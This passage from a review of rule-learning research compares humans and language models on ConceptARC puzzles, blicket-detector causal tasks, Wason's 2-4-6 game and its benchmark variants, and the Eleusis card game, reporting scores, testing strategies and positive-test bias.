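| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Gemini produced very few correct grids, though it identified the intended rule for almost a quarter of the items. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused the colour numbers. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 most, probably because o3 could use image-processing code to read the grid.

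Perception doesn't explain every failure, since even o3 stated the intended rule for only 40% of the images, compared with about 57% of the text items. Some of the missing rules may still result from misread grids, because a model that has misread an example will look for a rule that fits the misreading.

Producing the answer grid is a separate difficulty from finding the rule, even when the answer is written as text. On "clean up" puzzles, where the solver removes stray cells and must reproduce the rest of the grid, people got 89% right and o3 got 46.7%. On "count" puzzles, whose answers are often a single short row, people got 61% and o3 got 80%. These scores are weak evidence that o3 understood counting better than cleaning up, because the clean-up answers are much longer.

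These results are for models from 2025. Beger and colleagues didn't classify the rules given by any later models, and when they tested GPT-5.2 with symbols, they evaluated only its grids.

### Ten test grids for each rule

A rule that works by accident on one grid should eventually fail on others, but ConceptARC has only three test grids per puzzle. Its puzzles have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) addresses both problems with ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids.

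A program generates each puzzle from three parts: a layout, a way of selecting objects, and an action. For instance, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red dots around and inside it, the selection "whatever is inside the rectangle", and the action "turn it green". Changing the selection to "whatever is above the rectangle" would make a puzzle about a different concept. Mondorf and colleagues checked all the puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. A separate annotator who saw the puzzles without their labels identified the intended concept 96.75% of the time.

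The best of the eight language models tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right on average. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17%.

A solver with the right rule could still slip on one grid in ten, but random slips alone don't explain Qwen's scores. If Qwen had known every rule and made only random slips, a 23% rate of perfect puzzles would go with an average of about 86% per grid, not 63.48%. If its successes had instead been scattered at random over all the puzzles, an average of 63.48% would give ten out of ten only 1% of the time. Most likely, it had a reliable rule for some puzzles and, for many others, a rule that worked on only some of the grids. It may also have arrived at different rules on different attempts, as the models did in Beger's repeated runs.

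For 68.88% of the puzzles, at least one of the models solved each of the ten grids, so most of the failures can't be due to impossible puzzles.

Three examples may be too few for a learner without the right priors. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on only the examples in ConceptARC-100. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.59% of the test grids right and completed 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it got 77.4% right and completed 58.3%. That is better than any of the language models did, though they had only three examples. More examples can evidently make up for part of a learner's lack of inductive bias, but a person who needs only three is the more efficient learner in Chollet's sense.

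The scores by concept again depend on the answer's format. Qwen got 83.27% on "center" and 33.30% on "count", although "count" had been one of o3's better concepts in the original set. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the format explains this difference. In the original puzzles, the count is usually given as a separate bar, while in the new ones it is drawn over the input grid.

They also looked inside Qwen. They recorded its internal activity just after it had read the third example, and asked how often two puzzles with some property in common had more similar activity than two without it. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time. In the early layers, the activity mainly reflected the layout of the grids. In a later layer, where the grouping by action was strongest, the figures were:

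| Property the puzzles share | How often their activity was more similar |
|---|---|
| Action (such as recolouring or moving) | 73.4% |
| Concept (such as "inside and outside") | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Way of selecting objects | 57.7% |

Similar-looking grids don't fully explain the grouping by action. When Mondorf and colleagues compared only puzzles that closely resembled each other, the figure was still at least 71.6%. So Qwen seems to represent something general, such as "move the objects", across puzzles with quite different rules. This grouping is less obviously humanlike than the one the designers had in mind, because ideas such as "inside" enter these puzzles mainly through the selection of objects, the property Qwen's activity reflected least.

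None of this shows that Qwen uses these groupings to solve the puzzles. To find out, someone would have to change the model's activity and see whether its answers change, as Yang and colleagues did for ABA patterns.

Mondorf and colleagues chose eight language models with public weights so that others could repeat the experiment. They did not test the stronger closed models of late 2026 or newer open ones. Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 system, which runs on a later Qwen model and tests its programs before answering, would be an obvious candidate to test on the same ten grids.

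## The blicket detector and rules about causes

ARC's rules concern what things look like and where they are. Psychologists also study how people learn rules about causes, which a learner can test by acting. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel's *Detecting blickets* (2000) introduced a popular device for studying this, a machine that lights up and plays music when someone places certain objects, called blickets, on it. A child has to work out which objects are blickets.

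Gopnik and Sobel found that even two-year-olds sometimes decided whether an object was a blicket by its effect on the machine rather than by its colour or shape. Children also rarely called an object a blicket if it was associated with the light but didn't cause it. They sometimes misremembered objects that looked alike as having had the same effect when they had not.

### Causes and bystanders

Suppose a child sees four trials with objects A and B:

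1. A alone: the machine lights up.
2. B alone: it stays dark.
3. A and B together: it lights up.
4. A and B together again: it lights up.

A lights up the machine by itself and B doesn't. A was also there both times the machine lit up with B on it, so B wasn't the cause. A learner who only counted would still think B a fairly likely cause, because the machine lit up two of the three times B was on it.

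B's own record isn't enough to settle the matter, as two shorter sequences show:

| Trials | Machine lit up with B on it | Is B a blicket? |
|---|---|---|
| A: lit. B: dark. A and B: lit, twice. | 2 of 3 times | No |
| A and B: lit. A: lit. | 1 of 1 | Cannot tell |
| A and B: lit. A: dark. | 1 of 1 | Yes |

In both of the last two rows, the detector lights up every time B is on it, but the conclusion about B depends on the result for A. If A sets off the detector alone, A accounts for the light, and there is no evidence about B either way.

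*ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) contains 30,000 picture problems built from such sequences. In each problem, the solver sees six images of objects on a machine that is lit or dark, then must decide whether the machine would be "on", "off" or "undetermined" for each of four more sets of objects. Guessing is right about a third of the time. Neural networks did only slightly better, and tended to rely on how often an object and the light occurred together. Systems that combined a network for recognizing objects with a separate program for causal reasoning did better, but had trouble with cases like the second row. *REASONING GYM* (2025) includes a text version of ACRE in a collection of puzzles for training reasoning models, so a newer model's success on these problems might come from practice.

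### "Any one" and "both together"

The answers in the table assume that any one blicket is enough to start the machine, as it always is in ACRE. If the machine needs two blickets together, the last row means that A is a blicket too, and failed only because it was alone. Psychologists call the first kind of rule disjunctive and the second kind, which includes the rules in Bruner's card game, conjunctive.

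Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, tested which kind of rule people expect. They first used objects A, B and C to show four- and five-year-olds and university students how the machine worked. In the "any one" group, A and C each activated the machine alone. In the "both together" group, no object activated it alone, and the only pair that did was A with C.

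Everyone then saw the same trials with new objects. D alone left the machine dark three times, and E alone left it dark once. D and F together lit it up twice. If any one blicket is enough, F is a blicket and D is not. If the machine needs two, D and F are both blickets. The new trials fit either rule, so a person's answer about D reveals which rule they expected to find. The table gives the percentage of answers that D was a blicket:

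| Learners | After "any one" training | After "both together" training |
|---|---|---|
| Children, first experiment | 19% | 66% |
| Adults, first experiment | 6% | 23% |
| Children, second experiment | 32% | 92% |
| Adults, second experiment | 11% | 25% |

The second experiment dealt with two objections. Children might have named D just because it was on the machine when it lit up, so Lucas and colleagues added a trial with D, E and F together. The machine had then lit up on half of the trials with D and half of the trials with E, but children still chose D more often than E (92% against 68%). Adults might also have used the word "blicket" more strictly than children, so the researchers asked which objects people would use to start the machine. After "both together" training, 21 of 25 children chose more than one object, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one. Adults also did no better when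 the objects were flowers that might make a toy bear sneeze, and none of the 27 tested picked the flower that corresponded to D.

### Why adults did worse

Lucas and colleagues attribute the difference to adults' stronger prior expectations. Adults know of many effects that any one of several causes can produce, such as a fever, which can come from a virus or a bacterium. Effects that need a combination of causes, such as a microwave running only when it is plugged in and switched on, are plausibly less common.

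An adult can keep the familiar rule by assuming that the machine is unreliable. If C is the only blicket and the machine responds to it half the time, the probability of the results in the "both together" training, where C failed alone, worked with A and failed with B, is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. If the machine reliably responds only to A and C together, the same results are certain. The training therefore favours "both together" by 8 to 1. An adult who initially thought the unreliable machine 100 times more probable would still prefer that explanation by 12.5 to 1. A child who initially thought it only twice as probable would now prefer "both together" by 4 to 1.

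Those starting odds are invented, but Lucas and colleagues fitted a model that works in a similar way. It gives the probability that the machine lights up with n blickets on it as

P(lit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

Here b is a threshold and g is how sharply the probability rises around it. With a high g, one blicket is enough to activate the machine if b is below 1, and two are needed if b is between 1 and 2. The prior that best fitted the adults' answers had an average b of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, so any threshold above 1 was more than three standard deviations from the average. For children the average was 1.2 and the variance 1.9, so a wide range of thresholds seemed possible to them.

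Children may also search more widely among hypotheses, regardless of their priors. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) considers both explanations, but the 2014 experiments can't distinguish between them.

The adults' preference is also the opposite of Bruner's finding with cards, where "or" rules were harder than "and" rules. People's inductive bias evidently depends on what the rule is about, so a preference measured with rules about categories may not hold for rules about causes.

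### Letting the learner choose

Lucas's participants only watched, but for *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Eliza Kosoy and colleagues built a virtual detector that children could operate themselves. The 85 children explored about equally under both rules, averaging 12.4 actions under each. Seeing examples of both kinds of rule first mattered more. Children who had seen them tried about 5.4 different combinations of objects, compared with 3.8 for the others.

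The group also tested machines in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022). According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), agents trained in the virtual environment learned the causal structures they had practised but not new ones, and the language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the structure from observations.

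Adults do better when they choose the tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults experiment freely with four objects, while another 102 each watched one explorer's tests and results. When the machine needed both blickets, 69% of the explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% of that group identified the right objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people benefit from seeing the outcomes of tests they chose, but results that didn't match their tests may simply have confused the third group.

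Explorers ran more tests for "both together" rules than for "any one" rules, 9.6 against 6.4 on average. Samiei and colleagues say that "both together" rules require more evidence, but this is true only for someone who starts with single objects. Suppose A and B are the blickets:

| On the machine | "Any one" | "Both together" |
|---|---|---|
| A | lit | dark |
| B | lit | dark |
| C | dark | dark |
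| D | dark | dark |
| B, C, D | lit | dark |
| A, C, D | lit | dark |
| A, B, D | lit | lit |
| A, B, C | lit | lit |

The first four tests are enough to identify the "any one" rule and its blickets, but they reveal little about the "both together" rule because the machine stays off every time. The last four tests identify the "both together" rule completely, since leaving out A or B turns the machine off and leaving out C or D doesn't, but they reveal little about the "any one" rule. The two rules are equally easy for a learner who picks the right set of tests. The average adult began with single objects and moved gradually to pairs, so the extra tests may be another effect of expecting "any one" rules.

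### Language models as experimenters

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. At each step the model puts one object on the machine or takes one off, then reads whether the light is on. After at most 32 steps, it must identify the blickets. The instructions mention a hidden rule but not which kinds of rule are possible. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model R1 and several smaller open models.

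Eight objects and two kinds of rule give 2⁸ × 2 = 512 hypotheses. GX-Chen and colleagues report the average share of these that each model's tests eliminated, from which one can work out how many wrong hypotheses were left at the end:

| Who chose the tests | "Any one" | "Both together" |
|---|---|---|
| Program that computes the most informative step | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | less than 1 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 33 |
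| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 64 |
| Random steps | 29 | 63 |

On "both together" rules, R1 eliminated no more hypotheses than a random player did, although the random player always used all 32 steps and the models could stop early. The models also identified the blickets less accurately under these rules, across model families and several styles of prompt.

In one trial where the machine needed both objects 5 and 7, R1 added objects one at a time until adding object 7 turned on the light. It took 7 off, put it back, and concluded that 7 was the only blicket. It had not tried 7 alone, so its evidence fitted both kinds of rule, and it chose "any one".

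Poor tests were only part of the problem. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models a record of the program's ideal tests, accuracy on "both together" rules rose, but only R1 came close to perfect. GPT-4o still did worse on these rules than on "any one" rules, and in one answer it wrongly wrote that one object alone had lit the machine.

The researchers also gave models a text version of Lucas's experiment. Most models answered like adults and tended to reject the object in D's position even after "both together" training, whereas four-year-olds accepted it. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models picked up this bias from text that adults wrote, which is plausible but untested. Models don't share every human bias about causes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on problems with two causes and one effect, and most models did not show the typical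 human errors.

### Listing the hypotheses first

GX-Chen and colleagues address this by making the model consider rules it would otherwise neglect. As in the propose-and-check method for list functions, the model writes hypotheses as short programs, and a computer discards any that conflict with the results so far. Here the model also chooses its next step to eliminate as many of the remaining hypotheses as possible, and it writes new ones if none are left.

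Every hypothesis on the list counts equally, even if the model would have assigned it a low probability. With enough hypotheses, the models did as well on "both together" rules as on "any one" rules.

Some of this improvement may have come from the prompt for writing hypotheses, which included an instruction to consider rules where either one blicket or all of them must be on the machine. The original game gave no such hint, and a learner who already knows that a rule may require both blickets together has much less to discover.

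Results from 2026 suggest that stronger models need less help. Samiei and colleagues ran six models on the four-object task, 24 times for each rule. The table gives the percentage of runs in which some of them, and the adult explorers, got both the blickets and the rule right:

| Learner | "Any one" | "Both together" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
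| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| Adults | 94% | 67% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both types of rule. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models scored below the "top" humans on "both together" rules, but they defined "top" as a perfect score, so no model could have done better. The other models clearly show the bias.

Alderete and colleagues named both kinds of rule in their instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the right rule and blickets every time. They made the task harder by changing the rule without warning, from one that needed objects A and B to one that needed C, D and E. In the 30 runs where Claude saw at least one result after the change, it got the new rule right 22 times. All eight wrong answers named all five objects, as if Claude had stopped testing once it found that all five together worked. Software that guided it through testing combinations raised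 the score to 31 of 33. When the machine instead responded to the right pair only 70% of the time, Claude was right in 23 of 30 runs, and the software didn't help.

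## The 2-4-6 task and choosing what to test

In one blicket game, DeepSeek R1 settled on a rule without running the one test that could have shown it was wrong. People often do the same in a number puzzle that psychologists have used since 1960. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) asked 29 psychology students to work out a simple rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit. Students wrote down as many other triples as they liked, with a reason for choosing each one, and Wason said whether each fit the rule. They kept this written record so they didn't have to rely on memory. Wason asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

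The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Only 6 of the 29 students got it right on their first announcement. Another 10 got it on their second, and 21 had it by the end. The most common wrong answer at first was that the numbers go up in twos.

Here is the whole game of a first-year student who gave up after 45 minutes:

| Triples she tried | Fit? | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
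| 1 3 5, 16 18 20, 99 101 103 | Yes | Each number is two more than the last |
| 1 5 9 | Yes | The middle number is the average of the other two |
| 6 10 14, 7 11 15, 2 25 48 | Yes | The difference between the first two, added to the second, gives the third |
| 7 9 11, 11 12 13 | Yes | |
| 12 9 8, 77 75 71 | No | |

Her third rule restates her second, though she seems to have thought it was new. All nine of the triples that fit were evenly spaced, and the two that didn't fit were unevenly spaced. So even spacing, which Wason had already rejected twice, was still consistent with the answer she got for every triple. To rule it out, she needed to try an unevenly spaced triple in increasing order, such as 1, 2, 10. Another student, who announced the right rule after nine minutes, had tried 2, 6, 8.

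Wason also counted how often a student's triples conflicted with the reasons the student had given and how often they agreed with them. Students who were right the first time averaged 1.79 conflicts for every agreement, and those who were wrong averaged 0.24. The successful students also tried more triples before announcing a rule, 8 on average compared with fewer than 4 for the others. After Wason rejected a rule, more than half of the next triples still followed it. He concluded that very few intelligent young adults test their beliefs spontaneously when a problem doesn't look scientific.

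### When a positive test can refute a rule

Most of the triples were positive tests, meaning that the student's own hypothesis said they would fit. A negative test is a triple that the hypothesis says won't fit. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that a positive test can refute a hypothesis perfectly well. Whether it can depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table shows the possibilities for someone who thinks that the numbers go up in twos:

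| The hypothesis is | True rule, for example | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower than the rule | Increasing numbers | None | 2 4 7 fits |
| Broader than the rule | Consecutive even numbers, increasing | 1 3 5 doesn't fit | None |
| Overlapping with the rule | Three even numbers | 1 3 5 doesn't fit | 4 6 2 fits |
| Disjoint from the rule | Decreasing numbers | 6 8 10 doesn't fit | 6 4 2 fits |
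| The same as the rule | Numbers going up in twos | None | None |

In Wason's game, the hypothesis and the rule can't be disjoint, because 2, 4, 6 fits both the rule and any sensible hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, no test will refute it, but no finite number of tests can prove it, because there are infinitely many triples.

A learner usually can't tell which row applies. Klayman and Ha argue that positive tests are then often the better choice, because the things people try to explain tend to be uncommon. Suppose 10 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor uses a hypothesis to pick 10 people who are likely to have it, 5 of whom do. If the doctor examines one of the 10 people picked, the chance of finding a healthy person, which would refute the hypothesis, is 50%. If the doctor examines one of the other 990, the chance of finding a sick person, which would also refute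 it, is about 0.5% (5 in 990).

More generally, suppose the hypothesis and the true rule each cover a share p of all cases. A random positive test is then (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a random negative test. In the example, p is 1% and the ratio is 99. Positive tests are more likely to refute the hypothesis whenever p is below one half. The choice of test also depends on which mistake is worse. An employer who worries more about hiring bad applicants than about missing good ones should check the applicants who seemed competent, which is also positive testing.

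The argument assumes that the hypothesis is about the right size, and in Wason's game it is far too small. With numbers from 1 to 100, there are 161,700 increasing triples, but only 96 of them go up in twos. Every positive test gets a "yes", and the student becomes more confident with each one. Only a negative test can refute the hypothesis, but not every negative test does. The triple 6, 4, 2 gets a "no", which is what the hypothesis predicts. A random negative test from this range would refute "going up in twos" only about 16% of the time. Changing one thing about a triple that fits, as in 2, 4, 7, works better, and is much like what a conservative focuser does with Bruner's cards.

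### Two rules instead of one

In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues found a way to make positive testing work in Wason's game. They told people that every triple was either DAX or MED and asked them to find both rules. Increasing triples were DAX and all others were MED, so the problem was logically unchanged.

People in this version used even fewer negative tests than usual, according to Klayman and Ha, but they ran positive tests of both rules. Suppose someone thinks that DAX triples go up in twos and tries 1, 2, 10 as an example of MED. The experimenter answers "DAX", which refutes the DAX hypothesis. Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, put the success rate at over 60%, compared with about 20% in the standard task. They found an improvement even when they called the two kinds of triple "fits" and "does not fit", so the invented names didn't cause it.

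### Language models and number rules

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 50 hidden rules about three numbers. For each rule, a model could test up to 30 triples and then had one chance to state the rule as a line of code. It got no starting example like 2, 4, 6 to push it towards a narrow rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finding 14 of the 50 rules. For another 10, its answer had the main idea right but some details wrong, as it would if a model answered "increasing" when the rule also allowed equal numbers.

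OpenAI's o1-preview found 12 rules, using about 8 tests per rule compared with Claude's 16. It may have stopped testing too early. When the rule was that the product of the three numbers is odd, it answered that each number must be 1 or −1, which is too narrow, like the answers of Wason's students. Other models used their tests badly. For example, DeepSeek-v2.5 tested about 27 triples per rule, but about 10 of them were repeats.

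Banatt and colleagues also gave models the tests and answers from another model's games and asked only for the rule. When o1-mini chose its own tests, it found 13 rules. Given the tests chosen by a version of GPT-4o and their answers, it found 19, more than any model had found by choosing its own tests. Choosing informative tests and working out a rule from the answers are evidently separate skills.

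At about the same time, a group of AI safety researchers ran a small pilot experiment called Numberwang to learn whether language models could reason in general or only imitate reasoning. Safety researchers disagreed about this, so they were planning for very different futures. If existing methods led straight to human-level AI, there would be less time to prepare than if further breakthroughs were needed. The group also wanted to know whether models might soon do AI research by themselves, and saw Wason's game as a minimal version of science.

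In one study, researchers tested 11 models on ten hidden rules. For each rule, they gave the models three lists of whole numbers that fit it and let them test other lists. On average, the models found 11% of the rules. Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four, o1-preview found three, and no other model found more than one. The instructions repeatedly told the models to try to falsify their hypotheses, but they often didn't. Some kept a refuted rule by adding exceptions to it. The researchers called the results ambiguous, since most models did badly but the best ones showed some ability. With only ten rules, it is hard to conclude much more.

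### Measuring the bias and reducing it

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, built a larger version that stays closer to Wason's. Each game starts with a triple that fits the hidden rule and three other plausible rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits all of these:

- All three numbers are odd.
- The middle number is the largest.
- There are both positive and negative numbers.
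- At least one number is a multiple of 3.

Each of the four rules was the hidden rule in a separate game, so a model that always guessed the most obvious one would be wrong most of the time. The test set had 80 games. Each game had 45 rounds, and in each round the model stated its current guess at the rule, tested a triple and got a "yes" or "no". It never learned whether its guesses were right. The scoring was generous, because a game counted as solved if any guess was correct, even one the model later abandoned.

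Jhaveri and colleagues adapt Wason's measure of bias. A program checks whether each test triple fits the model's latest guess, and they divide the number of triples that don't fit (negative tests) by the number that do (positive tests). With ordinary instructions, all 11 models scored below 1, meaning they preferred positive tests. (Three Qwen models are counted twice, once with written reasoning and once without.) GPT-4o solved 11% of the games with a ratio of 0.25, or one negative test for every four positive ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 73% with a ratio of 0.66.

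Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two methods that psychologists had developed for people. One was the DAX and MED version of the game. The other, called Think-in-Opposites, told the model to pick a feature of the example, make a triple with the opposite feature and see whether it still fit. These are the average success rates:

| Models | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | DAX and MED |
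|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with written reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Both methods helped the reasoning models. DAX and MED lowered the average for the non-reasoning models, perhaps because they had to state two rules at once without being able to work them out first. Qwen3-32B, for example, dropped from 33% to 10% without reasoning but rose from 41% to 60% with it.

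Models can also learn the habit through training. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen models on tests that the same models had chosen when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction. The trained models solved more number games without the instruction and did better with the blicket detector. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, also improved at competition mathematics when it could retry problems it had got wrong. After five retries, it had solved 60% of the problems from one competition, compared with 33% before training. The larger Qwen3-32B's improvement was too small to be sure of.

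### From numbers to words

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words. Its hidden rules are broad categories, such as "animal" or "food", from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories and subcategories. The model first sees three items from a subcategory, such as three vertebrates when the rule is "animal", so its first hypothesis is usually too narrow, as in Wason's game.

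The model has 20 turns. On each turn, it either tests three new items and states its hypothesis, or guesses the rule. A separate copy of the same model gives the answers, and a set of three conforms only if every item fits the rule.

One game started with "thermoreceptor", "lateral line" and "third eye". GPT-5.2-Chat wrongly guessed that the rule was sensory organs or receptors. It later tried "heart", "kidney" and "lung", which tested whether the rule was broader. These words fit the rule, and it correctly guessed "anatomical body parts".

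Bertolazzi and colleagues ran 100 games with each of 12 models. GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most, 75%, followed by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. Reasoning did not guarantee success, since the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano solved only 12%.

Models that used a larger share of positive tests solved fewer games, with a correlation of −0.78. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and 66% to 82% of those from models without reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues checked whether wrong answers from the copy of the model that acted as judge could explain the failures, and found no clear effect.

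The correlation doesn't prove that negative testing caused the success, because a more capable model may be better at both choosing tests and interpreting the answers. Comparing games played by the same model avoids this problem. Positive tests made up 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it solved and 50% in those it failed. But harder games might have led to both more positive tests and more failures. Jhaveri and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of a cause, because they changed the instructions and kept the games the same.

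### What happened turn by turn

The share of positive tests is hard to interpret without knowing whether a negative test was needed. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-Mini compare each tested model's hypothesis with the hidden rule at every test, using the relations in Klayman and Ha's analysis. For nearly every model, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns, and on those turns only a negative test could refute it. The exception was GPT-5.2-Chat, whose hypotheses more often overlapped with the rule, so that either kind of test might have refuted them.

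The share of tests that refuted the hypothesis was 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Models that ran more positive tests refuted fewer of their hypotheses, with a correlation of −0.94. This is partly a result of the design, since the starting items lead to narrow hypotheses. If the hidden rules were usually narrower than the first guess, a preference for positive tests could be an advantage.

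Failed games had fewer hypotheses that were simply too narrow and more that only partly overlapped with the rule. In many of these games, the models proposed rules about spelling or sound, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such rule in 92% of its failed games.

One of these games started with "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid", and the hidden rule was "artifact", meaning anything made by people. GPT-5.2-Chat did well at first:

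1. It guessed that the items were devices with electromagnetic coils, then tried "capacitor", "resistor" and "diode", which don't need coils. They conformed.
2. It tried "gear", "spring" and "pulley", to see whether the rule covered only electrical parts. They also conformed.
3. It tried "happiness", "freedom" and "velocity", which didn't conform, and guessed "tangible physical objects". This was wrong.
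4. Several turns later, it tried "rock", "tree" and "river", which didn't conform, and guessed "man-made components of engineered systems". This was wrong too, but very close.

GPT-5.2-Chat then tried "chair", "car" and "computer" while considering the rule "contains the letter o". The words fit the hidden rule, and it guessed "contains the letter o", although "chair" and "car" have no "o". Next it tried "desk", "sofa" and "lamp", which also fit. By now "man-made objects" was consistent with every answer, but the model never guessed it. It moved on to "non-living things", syllable counts and "countable nouns" until it ran out of turns.

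Nine of its 14 tests in this game were negative. It had collected the evidence it needed but failed to draw the right conclusion. Banatt and colleagues had treated drawing conclusions as a separate skill from choosing tests.

### Is it confirmation bias?

Psychologists use "confirmation bias" for several habits, including choosing tests that one expects to get a "yes" and explaining away evidence against a belief. Klayman and Ha objected to the name for the first habit, because such tests are often the quickest way to find out that one is wrong. They called it a positive test strategy.

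Later experiments with people support them. According to *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently looked for disconfirming evidence when they only had to assess a hypothesis, but used another strategy when they also had to come up with it, as in Wason's game. *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task* found that people by default value triples that get a "yes" more highly, but are willing to use negative tests, and understand the results, when these help them reach a goal.

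Jhaveri and colleagues and Bertolazzi and colleagues both use "confirmation bias" for a preference for positive tests. For the models, too, "positive testing" seems the better name. It describes what the researchers counted, without implying that the models were protecting a belief. The habit also isn't the only thing that determines success. When the three Qwen models used written reasoning, they solved more games while choosing a smaller proportion of negative tests:

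| Model | Solved without reasoning | Negative tests per positive test | Solved with reasoning | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that reduced bias doesn't explain why reasoning helped. Reasoning may instead have helped the models think of better hypotheses or interpret the answers correctly.

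Some behaviour deserves the older name. A model in the Numberwang experiment that added exceptions to a refuted rule was keeping the rule despite the evidence. The students who went on testing a rule after Wason had rejected it were probably doing the same. GPT-5.2-Chat had almost the opposite problem in the "artifact" game, where it came close to the right rule and then switched to letters and syllables.

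### A famous puzzle as a test

Wason's original game is no longer a useful test for language models because it appears in textbooks, popular videos and many articles, nearly always with the answer. A model trained on a few of these accounts can reply "any increasing numbers" to 2, 4, 6 without testing anything, as can a person who knows the puzzle. Bertolazzi and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for using words.

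New rules keep a model from relying on a memorized answer. Banatt and colleagues note that a model can't solve WILT by matching a prompt to its answer, because every game begins with the same instructions. But the articles about Wason also recommend trying triples that you think won't fit. A model could follow that advice and do well on any of these games, even if it wouldn't think to look for counterexamples in a less familiar setting.

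This wouldn't obviously be cheating, since scientists also learn from others that they should try to refute their hypotheses, and applying that advice to a new rule takes some skill. The models didn't benefit much from it anyway. Jhaveri and colleagues' instructions closely follow Wason's wording, which should have made the puzzle easy to recognize, but every model still preferred positive tests.

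Newer models may well do better. All 12 models in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study, including GPT-5.2-Chat, are older than the leading models of December 2026.

### Knowing when to stop testing

Wason's students lost only time when they announced a wrong rule, but players of the card game Eleusis face a heavy penalty. Robert Abbott invented the game in the 1950s as a model of scientific discovery. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, turned it into a benchmark for language models in 2026.

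The hidden rule determines which cards a player may add to a line, for example "only red cards" or "each card must be higher than the last". Each turn, the model plays one card from a hand of 12, and feedback shows whether the rule allows it. The model also gives its best hypothesis with a confidence level, and can make an official guess. A round lasts up to 30 turns. The score drops by one point for each turn of delay and by two for each wrong guess.

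These penalties determine when a model should guess. If its hypothesis has probability p of being right, guessing now instead of a turn later saves one point with probability p and loses two with probability 1 − p. Guessing now is therefore better on average when p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above two thirds.

Hugging Face tested 15 models, counting one model at two reasoning settings, on 26 rules with three deals each. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 17.3, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0. GPT-5.2 Pro found the rule in 97% of rounds, more than any other model, but finished fifth. It made 0.13 wrong guesses per round, but once it had the right rule, it waited an average of 4.6 turns before guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 instead lost points through frequent wrong guesses.

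Most models were far too confident. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. They partly made up for this by guessing only when they reported very high confidence.

Hugging Face may go too far in concluding that knowing when to commit mattered almost as much as finding the rule. When it rescored the games without penalties and counted every correct hypothesis as a guess, the models gained about 3 to 6 points, but their ranking didn't change much. GPT-5.2 Pro is the clearest case of a model that ranked lower because of its timing. There are no human scores, so it is unclear whether people would time their guesses better.

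One result suggests that the models may have preferred positive tests, though Hugging Face didn't analyse this. The average score was 25 when the rule was "only spades" and 20 when it was "no spades", though the two rules are equally simple. If the rule is "no spades" and a player thinks it is "only red cards", every heart or diamond they play will be accepted, and they will find the mistake only by playing a club.

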